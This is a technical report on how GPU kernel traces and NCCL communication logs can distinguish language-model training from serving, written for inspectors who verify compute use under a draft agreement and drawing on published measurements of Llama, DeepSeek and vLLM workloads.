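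An older benchmark appears to contradict this. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the optimizer took about 37% of the step when Llama2-7B was trained on A800 GPUs with two samples of 350 tokens at a time. With 32 samples at a time, the optimizer's share fell to 5%.

| Run | Tokens per GPU | Forward (ms) | Backward (ms) | Update (ms) | Update share |
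|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2 samples | 700 | 75 | 250 | 194 | 37% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 32 samples | 11,200 | 901 | 2,652 | 188 | 5% |
| Worked example | 16,384 | 655 | 1,311 | 8 | 0.4% |

The update took almost the same time in both of their runs, while the passes took longer with more tokens. Each of their GPUs also seems to have updated the whole model instead of an eighth of it. For H100s that each update the whole model, the formula above gives the update 44% of the step with 700 tokens and 5% with 11,200. The measurements are therefore consistent, and the difference comes from the settings. Lower numerical precision also raises the update's share. Pati and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic roughly halved the time for BERT's two passes but didn't change the time for the update, which still used 32-bit numbers.

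The 1:2 ratio is much less exact in practice than in the derivation. In the run with two samples, the backward kernels took 2.9 times as long as the forward kernels, even excluding time spent waiting for communication. Simultaneous communication may be one cause, since a matrix product in the AMD traces ran 15–20% faster on the few GPUs that were not communicating at the time. Kurzynski and colleagues also found a backward attention kernel that took longer for one sample than for two, which they attributed to poor optimization. An inspector who required a ratio near 1:2 would therefore reject some genuine traces.

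Matrix products do not always take most of the time. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a much larger job, the further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Huawei's Ascend chips. One step contained 206,503 compute kernels. The paper reports that sparse attention, which selects a subset of the earlier tokens, took about a quarter of the compute time, more than all the matrix products combined. Its backward kernel was among the largest items. Sparse-attention kernels spend their time fetching scattered data, so counting operations would badly underestimate their duration. The Llama figures do not apply to every design, so an inspector needs an expected profile for the declared model and chip.

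### Recomputation, accumulation and LoRA

The weight gradient XᵀG uses the layer's input from the forward pass, so the GPU has to keep that input or compute it again. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a model produces about 20 such arrays per layer, each as wide as the model. For the example, at two bytes per number, they would fill:

2 × 20 × 16,384 tokens × 4,096 × 32 layers = 86 GB

This exceeds the H100's 80 GB even without the weights, so the job would have to use activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, for at least some layers. The GPU stores only the input to a block of layers and repeats that block's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. In the trace, forward kernels such as `flash_fwd_kernel` then reappear between the backward kernels. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2NT operations, so the backward pass takes 6NT and the example step grows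 to 2.6 s. The run by Zhang and colleagues with 32 samples used recomputation, and its backward pass took 2.9 times as long as the forward pass, close to the expected three. But the backward and forward kernels had the same ratio in the run without recomputation, so the repeated forward kernels are better evidence of recomputation.

Gradient accumulation makes weight updates less frequent. The job splits a large batch into micro-batches, runs a forward and backward pass for each, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once at the end. Suppose the eight GPUs train with batches of 4.2 million tokens. Each GPU then processes 32 micro-batches of 16,384 tokens, and at 1.97 s each, updates would be about 63 seconds apart. A ten-second window would contain an update only about one time in six. Backward kernels would still fill two-thirds of the window, so the absence of an optimizer step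 does not rule out training. In the AMD study, only one of the twenty recorded iterations, ten from each of two runs, included an optimizer phase.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes more of the evidence. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, BA. For an adapter of rank 8 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. Because W is frozen, the GPU doesn't compute the full-size weight gradient. It still computes the input gradient, because adapters in earlier layers depend on it. The backward pass therefore takes about 2NT operations, the same as the forward pass, and LoRA reduces the arithmetic by only a third.

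| Training method | Forward | Backward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2NT | 4NT | 1:2 |
| All weights, full recomputation | 2NT | 6NT | 1:3 |
| LoRA | 2NT | 2NT | 1:1 |
| LoRA, full recomputation | 2NT | 4NT | 1:2 |

LoRA with recomputation has the same ratio as ordinary training, but the size of the update can show whether the job is changing the whole model or only an adapter. Rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of the example model contain 3.4 million weights, about 0.04% of the total. Adam would move 95 MB to update them, which takes about 0.03 ms, so the update is easy to overlook in a crowded trace.

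The most detailed measurements of this case are in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026), which describes training LoRA adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro with full recomputation. The optimizer took less than 2% of each step. With several hundred tokens per step, the backward pass initially took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as the forward pass, although it involves only twice the arithmetic. The researchers traced the excess to Apple's MLX framework, which ran a slow general-purpose kernel because its fast kernel for the backward direction contained errors and was never called. After they repaired the fast kernel, the ratio fell to between 1.8 and 2.2 for the same job and the same arithmetic. MLX also gives the two directions different kernel names, `affine_qmm_t` for forward products and `affine_qmm_n` for input gradients, so a reader could identify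 the backward pass even without any full-size weight gradients.

A developer can shrink the backward pass further by putting adapters only in the later layers, because gradients don't need to go back past the earliest adapter. Geyko and colleagues found that adapting the last 18 of 36 blocks cut the step time by 40% and kept 88% of the improvement in accuracy across their test queries. With adapters on only the last six blocks and no recomputation, the backward pass would take about a sixth as long as the forward pass, so a short profiling window could easily miss it.

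These savings apply to adapting an existing model, which affects how worried an inspector should be. At 4NT operations, a LoRA run on the example model would need about 3 trillion tokens to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²³ operations for further training of old models, far more than people normally use to adapt a model.

### Optimizers on the CPU and models in a pipeline

The GPU runs no Adam kernels if the CPU performs the update, a technique called offloading that engineers use to save GPU memory. After each backward pass, the GPU sends its gradients to the CPU and later receives new weights. In the example, with 16-bit numbers and an update divided eight ways, each GPU would copy 2 GB in each direction. The trace lists these copies with their sizes. Serving software also moves data between the CPU and GPU, but it would rarely need to send out a weight-sized block and receive another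 of the same size at regular intervals.

How much offloading slows training depends on the number of tokens per step. On the A800s, Zhang and colleagues measured a drop from 6,101 to 394 tokens per second with one sample at a time, and from 22,609 to 12,322 with 64 samples and recomputation. A party could therefore keep optimizer kernels out of its traces while losing a little under half of its speed on that hardware, and perhaps less with a faster link to the CPU.

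Pipeline parallelism affects which parts of a step appear in a single trace. Each GPU holds only some of the layers. For instance, the example model could be split across eight GPUs with four layers on each. Micro-batches pass from one GPU to the next, and the gradients return in the opposite direction. Only the first GPU looks up the input tokens, and only the last computes the loss. In a common schedule, a GPU in the middle soon begins to alternate between one forward pass and one backward pass, each for a different micro-batch.

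GPUs also wait for one another at the beginning and end of each batch. If all stages are equally fast, each GPU is idle for a fraction (p − 1) / (m + p − 1) of the time, where p is the number of stages and m the number of micro-batches. With eight stages and 32 micro-batches, that is 18%. Sending and receiving data between stages also takes time. In the Ascend job, it accounted for 19% of all kernel time before the engineers optimized it. Intensive training can therefore leave idle gaps in a trace, and an inspector would need to look at what surrounds them before attributing them to irregular user traffic.

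Some schedules run the forward and backward passes at the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a PyTorch training trace of its own software in which a forward chunk and a backward chunk of four layers each overlap, so that one can compute while the other communicates. Because no single point in the trace separates the two passes, a reader would have to assign each kernel to a pass, using operator records or matrix shapes, and then add up the durations for each pass.

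The DeepSeek trace also shows that real training kernels can appear in a trace without a real training run. DeepSeek simulated a perfectly balanced workload for the recording, and the AMD measurements also used synthetic data. Both are ordinary engineering practice. A party asked by an inspector about a backward pass could therefore answer that it was benchmarking, and this might be true. If so, the chip-hours would have to be small enough for a benchmark.

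### Which marks are hardest to avoid

Most training traces share certain kernel names and phase ratios, but a developer can change either without losing much. Other signs come from work that training requires. The table starts with the signs that are easiest to avoid, leaving aside gradient exchange, which occurs only when several GPUs train together.

| Mark | How a job can train without it | Cost |
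|---|---|---|
| Familiar kernel names | Use other software or rename the kernels | Very low |
| Backward pass twice as long as forward | Use recomputation or LoRA, or freeze early layers | Low, and sometimes a saving |
| Gradient clipping | Leave it out | Less stable training |
| Adam kernels on the GPU | Offload the update or use a simpler optimizer | Slower steps or slower learning |
| Full-size weight gradients | Train only adapters | Limits what the model can learn |
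| Input gradients | Train only the last layer, or use no gradients | Severe for a new model |
| Repeated changes to trainable numbers | None | – |

The weight gradient is probably the most useful sign that a new model is being trained. Every matrix trained by ordinary gradient descent needs one for every batch, and computing a full-size weight gradient takes as much arithmetic as the forward product, so it lasts longer than a few microseconds. Weight gradients account for a third of the arithmetic in an ordinary step. Even a short trace has a good chance of including one, but it could miss the optimizer, which may not run for a minute at a time.

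The input gradient appears in more kinds of training, including LoRA, but it also appears more often in work that isn't training. Researchers compute it to find out which words in a prompt influenced an answer, or to search for prompts that cause unwanted outputs. Prompt tuning is harder to classify. It uses the backward pass to adjust numbers placed before the user's text, without changing any of the model's weights. The trace would show input gradients through the whole model and a tiny update. Whether that counts as training depends on whether the agreement treats those numbers as model parameters.

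### Training without gradients

A method that never computes gradients removes almost every mark in the table. In a simple version, the program draws a random number for each weight, giving a list z, and runs the model twice: once with the weights nudged slightly towards z and once away from it. It then compares the two losses, L:

s = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

w ← w − ηsz

The value s estimates how steeply the loss changes in the direction z, and the weights move along z accordingly. There is no backward pass, so the GPU does not have to keep the forward pass's intermediate results. Geyko and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models this way on phones, where memory is scarce.

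The trace would consist mostly of forward passes. For the example model on a single H100, each step with 16,384 tokens would contain two forward passes of 0.66 s each. The program would also have to rewrite the weights about three times per step, first to nudge them one way, then to nudge them the other way, and finally to restore and update them. Each rewrite reads and writes 16 GB and takes about 10 ms. Long elementwise kernels that cover all of the weights, alongside random-number generation, would be unusual in a serving job. But if the program nudged only a small adapter, those kernels would shrink, as the Adam update does under LoRA. Related methods score the text that many slightly different models generate, and their traces would contain prefill and decode, as a server's would.

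The main protection against this is that it is inefficient. Two forward passes yield a single number, s, while one backward pass yields a separate gradient for each of the 8 billion weights. If z comes from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared length of the estimate sz is about N times that of the true gradient, so most of each step is noise. In the worst case, a job would need about N times as many steps. Adapting a trained model seems to need far fewer, which is why the method is practical there. Nobody appears to have trained a competitive large language model from scratch this way, and under current methods a party with a limited number of unexplained chip-hours would have little reason to try. If that changed, an inspector would have to compare the weights at two times, because a profiler trace does not record their values.

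## What serving looks like in a trace

Serving leaves records that ordinary training doesn't, mostly from the key-value cache and token-by-token decode. An inspector can't identify serving from the absence of backward kernels and optimizer updates alone, because some training windows lack them too.

### One request from prompt to answer

Companies usually serve language models with an engine, a program that gathers requests from many users and runs them on the GPU together. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes vLLM's code as of August 2025. The engine runs a loop, and in each step it selects some requests, runs the model once and chooses the next token for each.

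Suppose a user sends the example model a prompt of 4,096 tokens. The engine first reserves memory for the prompt's keys and values in a paged cache, which is divided into blocks of 16 tokens that can lie anywhere in GPU memory. The engine keeps a table of each request's blocks. Each block takes 2.1 MB across all 32 layers, and the prompt needs 256 blocks.

The first step is prefill, in which the linear layers run as large matrix products with 4,096 rows. In every layer, a short kernel writes the new keys and values into the cache. After the last layer, the engine keeps only the output for the final token and uses it to score each token in the vocabulary. It then samples the first token of the answer, which means picking it at random, weighted by those scores.

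In the decode steps that follow, the matrix products have only one row per request, and the attention kernel uses the table to find the request's blocks. When the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit, the engine frees the blocks.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled vLLM on an H100, a Hopper GPU. The table lists the main kernels it found.

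| Work | Kernel name | In prefill | In decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | Begins with `nvjet_hsh` | One row per prompt token | One row per request |
| Cache write | `reshape_and_cache_flash` | Adds the whole prompt | Adds one token per request |
| Attention | `FlashAttnFwdSm90` | Compares prompt tokens with one another | Reads all earlier tokens from the cache |
| Joining partial attention results | `FlashAttnFwdCombine` | Short | Short |

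Prefill and decode share most of these kernel names. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overlap on an older GPU, the A100. The five most time-consuming kernels took over 90% of prefill time and over 85% of decode time, and they were of the same types in both phases. A reader therefore has to tell prefill from decode by the kernels' sizes and durations.

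The cache write is the most informative name in the table, since an ordinary training step doesn't need a paged cache. It is easy to overlook because it can take very little of the decode time, less than 2% in a study by Siavashi and colleagues.

### Why decode waits for memory

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every GPU has a break-even value, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory rate. For the example H100, that is:

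989 × 10¹² operations per second / 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second = 295 operations per byte

Below 295, the kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory. Above it, arithmetic is the limit.

A linear layer with *N* weights and *T* rows of input performs 2*NT* operations. At 16 bits, its weights take 2*N* bytes. If the inputs and outputs are small enough to ignore, the intensity is 2*NT* / 2*N* = *T*, so a decode step for 64 requests performs about 64 operations per byte, well under the break-even value. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the inputs and outputs are too large to ignore, but the 4,096 by 14,336 layer still performs about 1,800 operations per byte.

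More requests raise the intensity of the linear layers because all the requests use the same weights. Attention's intensity stays the same because each request has its own cache. In the example model, 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so the GPU uses each cached number for four queries. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so the GPU does eight operations per two-byte number, an intensity of 4 operations per byte.

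### A decode step for 64 requests

Suppose the example GPU is decoding for 64 users at once, each with 4,096 tokens in the cache. One step has to read:

Weights: 16 GB, or 4.8 ms at 3.35 TB per second

Cache: 64 × 4,096 × 131,072 bytes = 34.4 GB, or 10.3 ms

The step therefore takes at least 15 ms. Its linear layers need about 10¹² operations, which would take 1 ms at the peak rate, and attention adds about 0.1 ms. The GPU produces at most 64 tokens every 15 ms, or about 4,250 per second.

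About 130 of these steps would fit into one 1.97-second training step. The kernels are also much shorter. The multiplication that took 1.6 ms in the training excerpt takes at least 36 microseconds in decode, most of it spent reading the layer's weights. A decode trace repeats the same few hundred short kernels dozens of times per second, whereas a training trace repeats its cycle only every second or two.

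Training steps with the same batch size take about the same time, but the duration of a decode step depends on the length of the conversations in the batch. Each decode step adds 64 entries (8.4 MB) to the cache, which makes the next step 2.5 microseconds longer. After a thousand steps with no new conversations, a step would take 2.5 ms longer than the first. When a conversation of 4,096 tokens ends, the next step is about 0.16 ms shorter. These differences are too small to see between neighbouring steps, but a long window should contain gradual rises and sudden drops in step duration.

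### Measurements on a Hopper GPU

Siavashi and colleagues measured how closely real kernels follow this account. They used a single H100 NVL, which has 94 GB of memory and a memory rate of 3.9 TB per second, higher than the example's. They ran four models with 8 to 32 billion weights and varied the context length and the number of requests, for 104 combinations. They read the hardware counters for each kernel with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute.

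They also separated two kinds of prefill. In cold prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt. In warm prefill, it already has the keys and values for an earlier part of the conversation and processes only the new text. The figures below cover the linear layers of all four models, except the experts in the one mixture-of-experts model.

| Phase | Mean compute utilization | Share of stalls spent waiting for memory |
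|---|---|---|
| Cold prefill | 92% | 19–36% |
| Warm prefill | 25% | 72–83% |
| Decode | 9% | 70–84% |

During decode, the same layers used about 64% of the memory bandwidth on average, so the GPU was busy moving data while doing little arithmetic. A decode step took 5.27 ms for Llama 3 8B with one request and 2,048 tokens of context. Reading the weights and cache at the full 3.9 TB per second would take 4.2 ms, which is reasonably close to the measured time.

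The memory limit is a much worse estimate of step time for a large batch. The same model with 32 requests of 8,190 tokens has a 34 GB cache, almost exactly the size in the worked example. Siavashi and colleagues report 1.52 ms per token, or about 49 ms per step, while the memory limit is only 13 ms. It isn't clear why the linear layers took 58% of the time and attention only 33%, when the cache holds about twice as many bytes as the weights. An inspector can use the memory limit to reject a decode step that is too short, but shouldn't use it to predict how long a genuine one will take.

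High utilization does not rule out decode either. In decode with 32 requests, Qwen3-14B reached 72% compute utilization in its linear layers, close to the bottom of the range for cold prefill. The counter overstates the useful work because this GPU multiplies 16-bit matrices in groups of 64 rows. When only 32 rows hold real tokens, the GPU fills the rest with zeros, and the counter includes those rows. Power draw is also a poor guide to the phase. *HAWK* (2026) compared prefill and decode and found that a GPU's power does not closely follow its computational efficiency.

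These measurements come from one GPU and one set of software, and the warm prefill cases reused more than 99% of the prompt. The reused share varies in real conversations, so many prefills will fall between the first two rows of the table.

### What changes the pattern

Continuous batching lets the engine admit or release requests after every step, so real servers rarely run one prefill followed by a long series of identical decode steps. If the 64 users send prompts of about 4,096 tokens and receive answers averaging 500 tokens, a new request starts about every eight steps. Eight decode steps take 0.12 s, and one prefill takes 0.16 s at 400 TFLOP/s, so this GPU would spend more than half of its time on large matrix products while only serving. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift on an A100, where prefill became the larger part of the total time for 128-token answers once prompts exceeded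 about 2,000 tokens.

A long prefill would delay every other request's next token. With chunked prefill, the engine splits the prompt and processes one piece per step alongside the decode requests. A 512-token chunk and 64 decode requests make a step with 576 rows, enough to make the linear layers compute-bound while attention remains memory-bound.

Prefill is shorter when the engine reuses cached tokens from earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues found that prefill time rises almost linearly with the number of tokens not yet in the cache, so an inspector could use a prefill's duration to estimate how many tokens the engine processed. The inspector would have to measure the rate on the declared hardware, because the published figures disagree. For Qwen2.5-32B, Wang and colleagues give a fitted rate of 0.06 ms per token, but they also report 1.24 s for a 4,096-token prompt, which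 is 0.30 ms per token.

Speculative decoding puts more tokens into each decode step. A method that takes little compute, such as a small draft model or a search for repeated phrases, proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. If it checks four tokens for each of 64 requests, the matrix products have 256 rows and the intensity comes close to 295. A draft model also adds short kernels between the checks.

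Some companies run prefill and decode on separate machines, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes as common. A trace from a prefill machine then contains no decode steps. It should contain transfers of cache data, about 537 MB for each 4,096-token prompt, and the decode machine should receive the same amount.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large linear layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so a decode step for one request reads 8 experts per layer. A larger batch reads more because different tokens use different experts. If the choices were random, 8 requests would need about 52 experts and 64 requests nearly all of them. Siavashi and colleagues found that the expert kernels reached only 30–32%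 utilization in cold prefill, so a threshold based on ordinary models would misclassify them. Gordic notes that when a server runs several copies of a model under vLLM, an idle copy runs a dummy forward pass whenever another copy has work, so a serving trace can include forward passes that process no requests.

### Reading the step labels

The engine can label each step in the trace with information about its requests. According to SGLang's *Benchmark and Profiling*, the labels distinguish prefill (`EXTEND`), decode (`DECODE`), both together (`MIXED`) and the checking of proposed tokens (`TARGET_VERIFY`). An optional setting adds the numbers of new and cached tokens. For the worked example, the label would give 64 requests, 64 new tokens and 262,144 cached tokens. A reader could then calculate that the step has to read 34 GB of cache, and check whether it lasted long enough to do so.

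AMD's *Generate a PyTorch inference performance report* (2026) describes a tool that uses such labels to separate decode-only steps from those that include prefill. It also gives a formula for how common the latter should be in a steady benchmark, which is equivalent to:

share of steps with prefill = simultaneous requests / average answer length in tokens

With 64 requests running at once and 500-token answers, about 13% of steps would include prefill, provided each prompt takes a single step. Chunked prefill would raise the share because it splits a prompt across several steps. An inspector could compare the share with the traffic the inspected party declared.

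The engine supplies the labels as text, so they need to be checked against the kernels. Tensor shapes would be the most useful evidence for this, but they are often missing, because vLLM leaves them out of its traces by default and CUDA graphs drop them even when shape recording is on. The number of blocks in a kernel is only a partial substitute. In Llama 3 8B, the kernel that computes queries, keys and values launched 96 blocks in every decode test with one to eight requests, and the main attention kernel always launches 132. Duration is more helpful for larger matrix products. *WaveTune* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that on an H100, duration rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of blocks when the tile size, the work per block and the number of rounds the blocks need on the GPU all stay the same.

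The inspector should also ask how the inspected party recorded the trace. SGLang can profile prefill and decode separately, so a file may lack prefill only because of that setting.

### Forward passes that aren't answers to users

Answering users is only one of many reasons developers run models without training them. The published measurements above cover only serving, so the comparisons here are deductions from what each job has to compute.

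Prefill most resembles the forward pass of training, because both process many tokens in parallel. They differ most clearly after the last layer, where prefill needs vocabulary scores for only one position per prompt, while training needs them for every token to compute the loss. For 4,096 tokens, the example model's output layer would take about 11 ms in training and 0.3 ms in prefill. Training normally also has gradient recording on and writes nothing to a paged cache. These details are unnecessary if the trace covers a slightly longer window. The forward pass of the example training step lasts 0.66 s, so any complete window longer than that would include backward kernels.

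Evaluation is harder to classify because developers do it in two ways. They can measure the model's loss on text it has not seen, which scores every token without a backward pass. They can also have the model write answers to test questions, usually with the same engine that serves customers. The trace then contains the same prefill, cache writes, decode and sampling as a customer's request, and the kernel records do not show who sent the question.

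An embedding job turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, often for a search engine. You can tell it from ordinary text generation in a trace because it doesn't need vocabulary scores or sampling. The trace can't show what the embeddings are for, and a company might use them to answer a customer's search or to remove duplicates from a training set.

Developers also use models to score existing text. The model computes the log-probability of each possible token, and a short kernel picks out the values for the tokens actually in the text. This is nearly the same calculation as the training loss. Scoring can rank search results or grade multiple-choice tests, and some serving engines offer it to customers. It also occurs within training projects, for instance when a large model scores text so that a smaller one can learn to imitate it. In that case, only the smaller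 model's GPUs run backward passes.

Reinforcement learning causes the most serious confusion between training and serving. The model generates answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generation can run in an ordinary serving engine, so its kernels may be identical to a chatbot's. The main difference is that the training GPUs keep sending new weights, 16 GB at a time for the example model. A server also loads weights when it starts or switches models, but customer traffic would not easily explain repeated loads of the same size.

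A short window will probably miss these updates. In the worked example, generating one token takes 0.235 ms of GPU time. If each GPU generates 500,000 tokens between updates, the updates are about two minutes apart, and a ten-second window would include one about one time in twelve.

| Work | Record that separates it from answering users | When the trace can't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Training forward pass | Loss for every token, then backward kernels | The window ends before the backward pass |
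| Evaluation by loss | Scores for every token and no decode | The question is whether the model is still in training |
| Evaluation by written answers | None | Always |
| Embedding | No vocabulary scores or sampling | The question is what the embeddings are for |
| Scoring text | Log-probabilities for every token | Customers also pay for scoring |
| Generation for reinforcement learning | Repeated arrival of new weights | The window falls between two updates |

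Steady traffic does not settle the last case. Generation for training can keep a server full day and night, while chat traffic varies, but ordinary customers also buy large batch jobs. Gordic lists data cleaning and synthetic training data generation among the uses of offline inference. Generating synthetic data leaves even less evidence than reinforcement learning, because the generating model's weights need not change.

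A forward-only window can therefore come from inside a training project, and such windows may outnumber those with backward passes. Suppose a reinforcement learning project trains once on each token it generates and spends negligible time processing prompts. At 400 TFLOP/s, training the example model on a token takes 0.12 ms of GPU time, about half as long as generating it. Generation would then take about two-thirds of the project's GPU time, or more if decode ran slower than the memory limit. An inspector who sampled one short window at random would see only serving kernels about two-thirds of the time.

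More windows from the same GPUs would help only if those GPUs also do the training. If the project uses separate machines for generation, those machines might never run a backward kernel. The inspector would then need evidence from outside the kernel list, such as where the prompts came from, where the outputs went and whether the weights changed between two dates.

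## What logs of communication between GPUs add

GPUs working together on one model have to exchange data, and what they exchange depends on whether they are training or serving the model. On NVIDIA hardware, most programs exchange this data through NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library. AMD's equivalent, RCCL, has the same operations.

A kernel trace already lists the collectives that ran while it was recording, but a separate communication log can be much smaller, so a data centre could record one throughout a training job. The log also records which group of GPUs took part in each exchange. An inspector could use it to estimate how many GPUs belong to a job, or to look for gradient exchanges over a week instead of ten seconds.

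### The operations

NCCL gives each GPU in a group a number, called its rank. The table describes a group of k GPUs and follows the definitions in NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*.

| Operation | Each GPU supplies | Each GPU receives |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | N numbers | The N sums over all GPUs |
| Reduce-scatter | k × N numbers | Its own N of the k × N sums |
| All-gather | N numbers | All k × N numbers |
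| All-to-all | N numbers for each GPU | N numbers from each GPU |
| Broadcast | Nothing, except for one sender with N numbers | The sender's N numbers |

A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same result as an all-reduce. In a point-to-point transfer, one GPU sends data and another receives it.

### What NCCL and PyTorch can record

NVIDIA's *Logging* describes the simplest record, NCCL's debug log, which is a text file. With the right settings, each all-reduce adds a line with the number of elements, a code for their data type, and the group of GPUs. The default settings omit all-reduces and other collectives and put timestamps only on warnings, so a default log shows little more than how the job started.

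Since version 2.23, NCCL can also pass its events to an outside program, called a profiler plugin. NVIDIA's *NCCL Profiler Plugin Documentation* warns that the "stop" event for a collective means only that NCCL has queued the collective. Plugins originally had to use other events to estimate when the collective actually finished, but newer versions of the interface supply start and stop times from the GPU.

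NCCL Inspector is a ready-made plugin that writes one record per operation. The sample record in NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* comes from rank 2 in a group of eight GPUs on one machine. It describes all-reduce number 1,407, which covered 17,179,869,184 bytes in 61,974 microseconds, or about 277 GB per second.

In NVIDIA's second sample, a reduce-scatter also among eight GPUs, the size field evidently gives one GPU's share of the data. It lists 2.1 GB, but the listed bandwidth is correct only for a total of 17.2 GB. An inspector who took the field for the total would underestimate the exchange by a factor of eight.

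Flight Recorder is a PyTorch tool for explaining why a job has stopped. According to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs*, it keeps the latest 2,000 operations by default and can write them to one file per rank when a job times out or on request. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* reports that Meta has turned on the setting that writes these files after a timeout for all jobs in most of its training systems.

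| Field | Debug log | NCCL Inspector | Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size | Number of elements | Bytes | Array shapes |
| Data type | Yes | Absent from NVIDIA's samples | Yes |
| Group | Identifier, number of ranks | Identifier, number of ranks and machines | Name, list of ranks |
| Time | Off by default | Duration, with start times optional | Launch time, with duration optional |
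| Calling code | No | No | Yes |

A separate communication log may be unnecessary for a period that the inspected party has already profiled. AMD's *Analyze collectives with the NcclAnalyser SDK* (2026) describes a tool that calculates message sizes, bandwidth and differences in start time between GPUs from ordinary PyTorch trace files.

### What each way of dividing the work sends

In data-parallel training, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes different text. The GPUs must add up their gradients before each update, or the copies will become different. The example model has 8 billion gradients, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits each.

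With plain data parallelism, the weights, gradients and Adam's two averages for Llama 3 8B, all at 32 bits, would take 128 GB on every GPU, and an H100 has 80 GB. Kurzynski and colleagues trained their Llama 3 8B model with fully sharded training, which stores only a slice of each of these on each GPU. Before the forward pass through a layer, an all-gather assembles the layer's weights on every GPU, and the GPUs delete the extra weights afterwards. A second all-gather assembles the weights again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then adds up the gradients and leaves each GPU with the sums for its own slice of the weights, which it updates locally.

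One layer of the example model has 218 million weights, or 436 MB at 16 bits. A training step has 64 all-gathers and 32 reduce-scatters of this total size, plus a few for the input and output tables. The all-gathers alone don't prove training, because evaluating a sharded model also requires gathering its weights. The reduce-scatters are much stronger evidence, because a forward pass doesn't require adding up 218 million numbers per layer across GPUs.

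Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among the GPUs, and both training and serving use it. Each GPU computes part of a sum for every token, and an all-reduce adds the parts. This normally happens twice per layer in the forward pass, after attention and after the last large linear layer. Training adds two more all-reduces per layer in the backward pass. Some programs replace each all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, so a reduce-scatter can also appear in serving.

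Expert parallelism puts a mixture-of-experts model's experts on different GPUs. One all-to-all operation sends the tokens to their experts and another returns the results, and training repeats both for the gradients. Models other than language models also use all-to-all. PyTorch's example of its use is TorchRec, a library for recommendation systems.

| Arrangement | Main communication | Size depends on |
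|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | All-reduce of gradients | Weights |
| Fully sharded training | Two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter per layer | Weights |
| Tensor-parallel training | Four all-reduces per layer | Tokens |
| Tensor-parallel serving | Two all-reduces per layer | Tokens |
| Pipeline training | Point-to-point transfers in both directions | Tokens |
| Pipeline serving | Point-to-point transfers, mostly in one direction | Tokens |
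| Expert-parallel training | Four all-to-alls per layer | Tokens |
| Expert-parallel serving | Two all-to-alls per layer | Tokens |
| Separate prefill and decode | Point-to-point transfer of the cache | Prompt tokens |

The last column is often more useful than the name of the operation. Gradient messages stay the same size from step to step because the number of weights doesn't change. Most serving messages grow and shrink with the traffic. In a cache transfer for the example model, for instance, each prompt token adds 131,072 bytes.

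### Why an all-reduce alone proves nothing

Suppose eight H100s serve the example model with tensor parallelism and are decoding for 64 requests. Each token's data consists of 4,096 numbers of two bytes, so one all-reduce covers:

64 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB

A decode step makes 64 all-reduces, two per layer. Each GPU has to read an eighth of the weights and the cache, which takes at least 1.9 ms if every request has 4,096 tokens in the cache. The table compares this with data-parallel training on the same number of GPUs, using the 1.97-second step from the earlier example. The comparison leaves out the memory problem. Fully sharded training would solve it but move about 50% more data, because it adds a second all-gather to the reduce-scatter and all-gather that make up an all-reduce.

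| | Data-parallel training | Tensor-parallel decode |
|---|---|---|
| Total size per step | 16 GB | 34 MB |
| Size of each message | Up to the whole 16 GB, fixed | 0.5 MB, changes with the number of requests |
| Time between steps | 1.97 s | 1.9 ms or more |
| Place in the step | During or after the backward pass | Throughout |
| Average rate | 8 GB per second | Up to 18 GB per second |

The timing of exchanges distinguishes training from decoding better than their type or average rate. Both logs would consist mostly of all-reduces in a group of eight, and a fast decode server could exchange more data per second than the training job. But the decode all-reduces could be as little as 30 microseconds apart, while the training job exchanges no gradients during its forward pass, which lasts 0.66 s. With gradient accumulation over 32 micro-batches, it could go about a minute between gradient exchanges.

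Analysts need to read message sizes as a series, because training and serving can produce messages of the same size. Training software rarely sends all 16 GB at once. It commonly combines small gradient arrays into one message and cuts large arrays into several, as *dPRO* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes. If a job sends each matrix's gradients separately, the message for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 33,554,432 bytes. A tensor-parallel server that processes a 4,096-token prompt makes all-reduces of the same size. NVIDIA's sample debug log includes an all-reduce of 33,554,432 bytes, and that line alone doesn't show which kind of work produced it.

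A few seconds of log would normally be enough to distinguish the training job from the server. The training job would also send the gradients of its larger matrices, at 117 MB each, and would repeat the same mixture of sizes at every update. The server would make 64 all-reduces of equal size for one prompt, then use a different size for the next batch of tokens.

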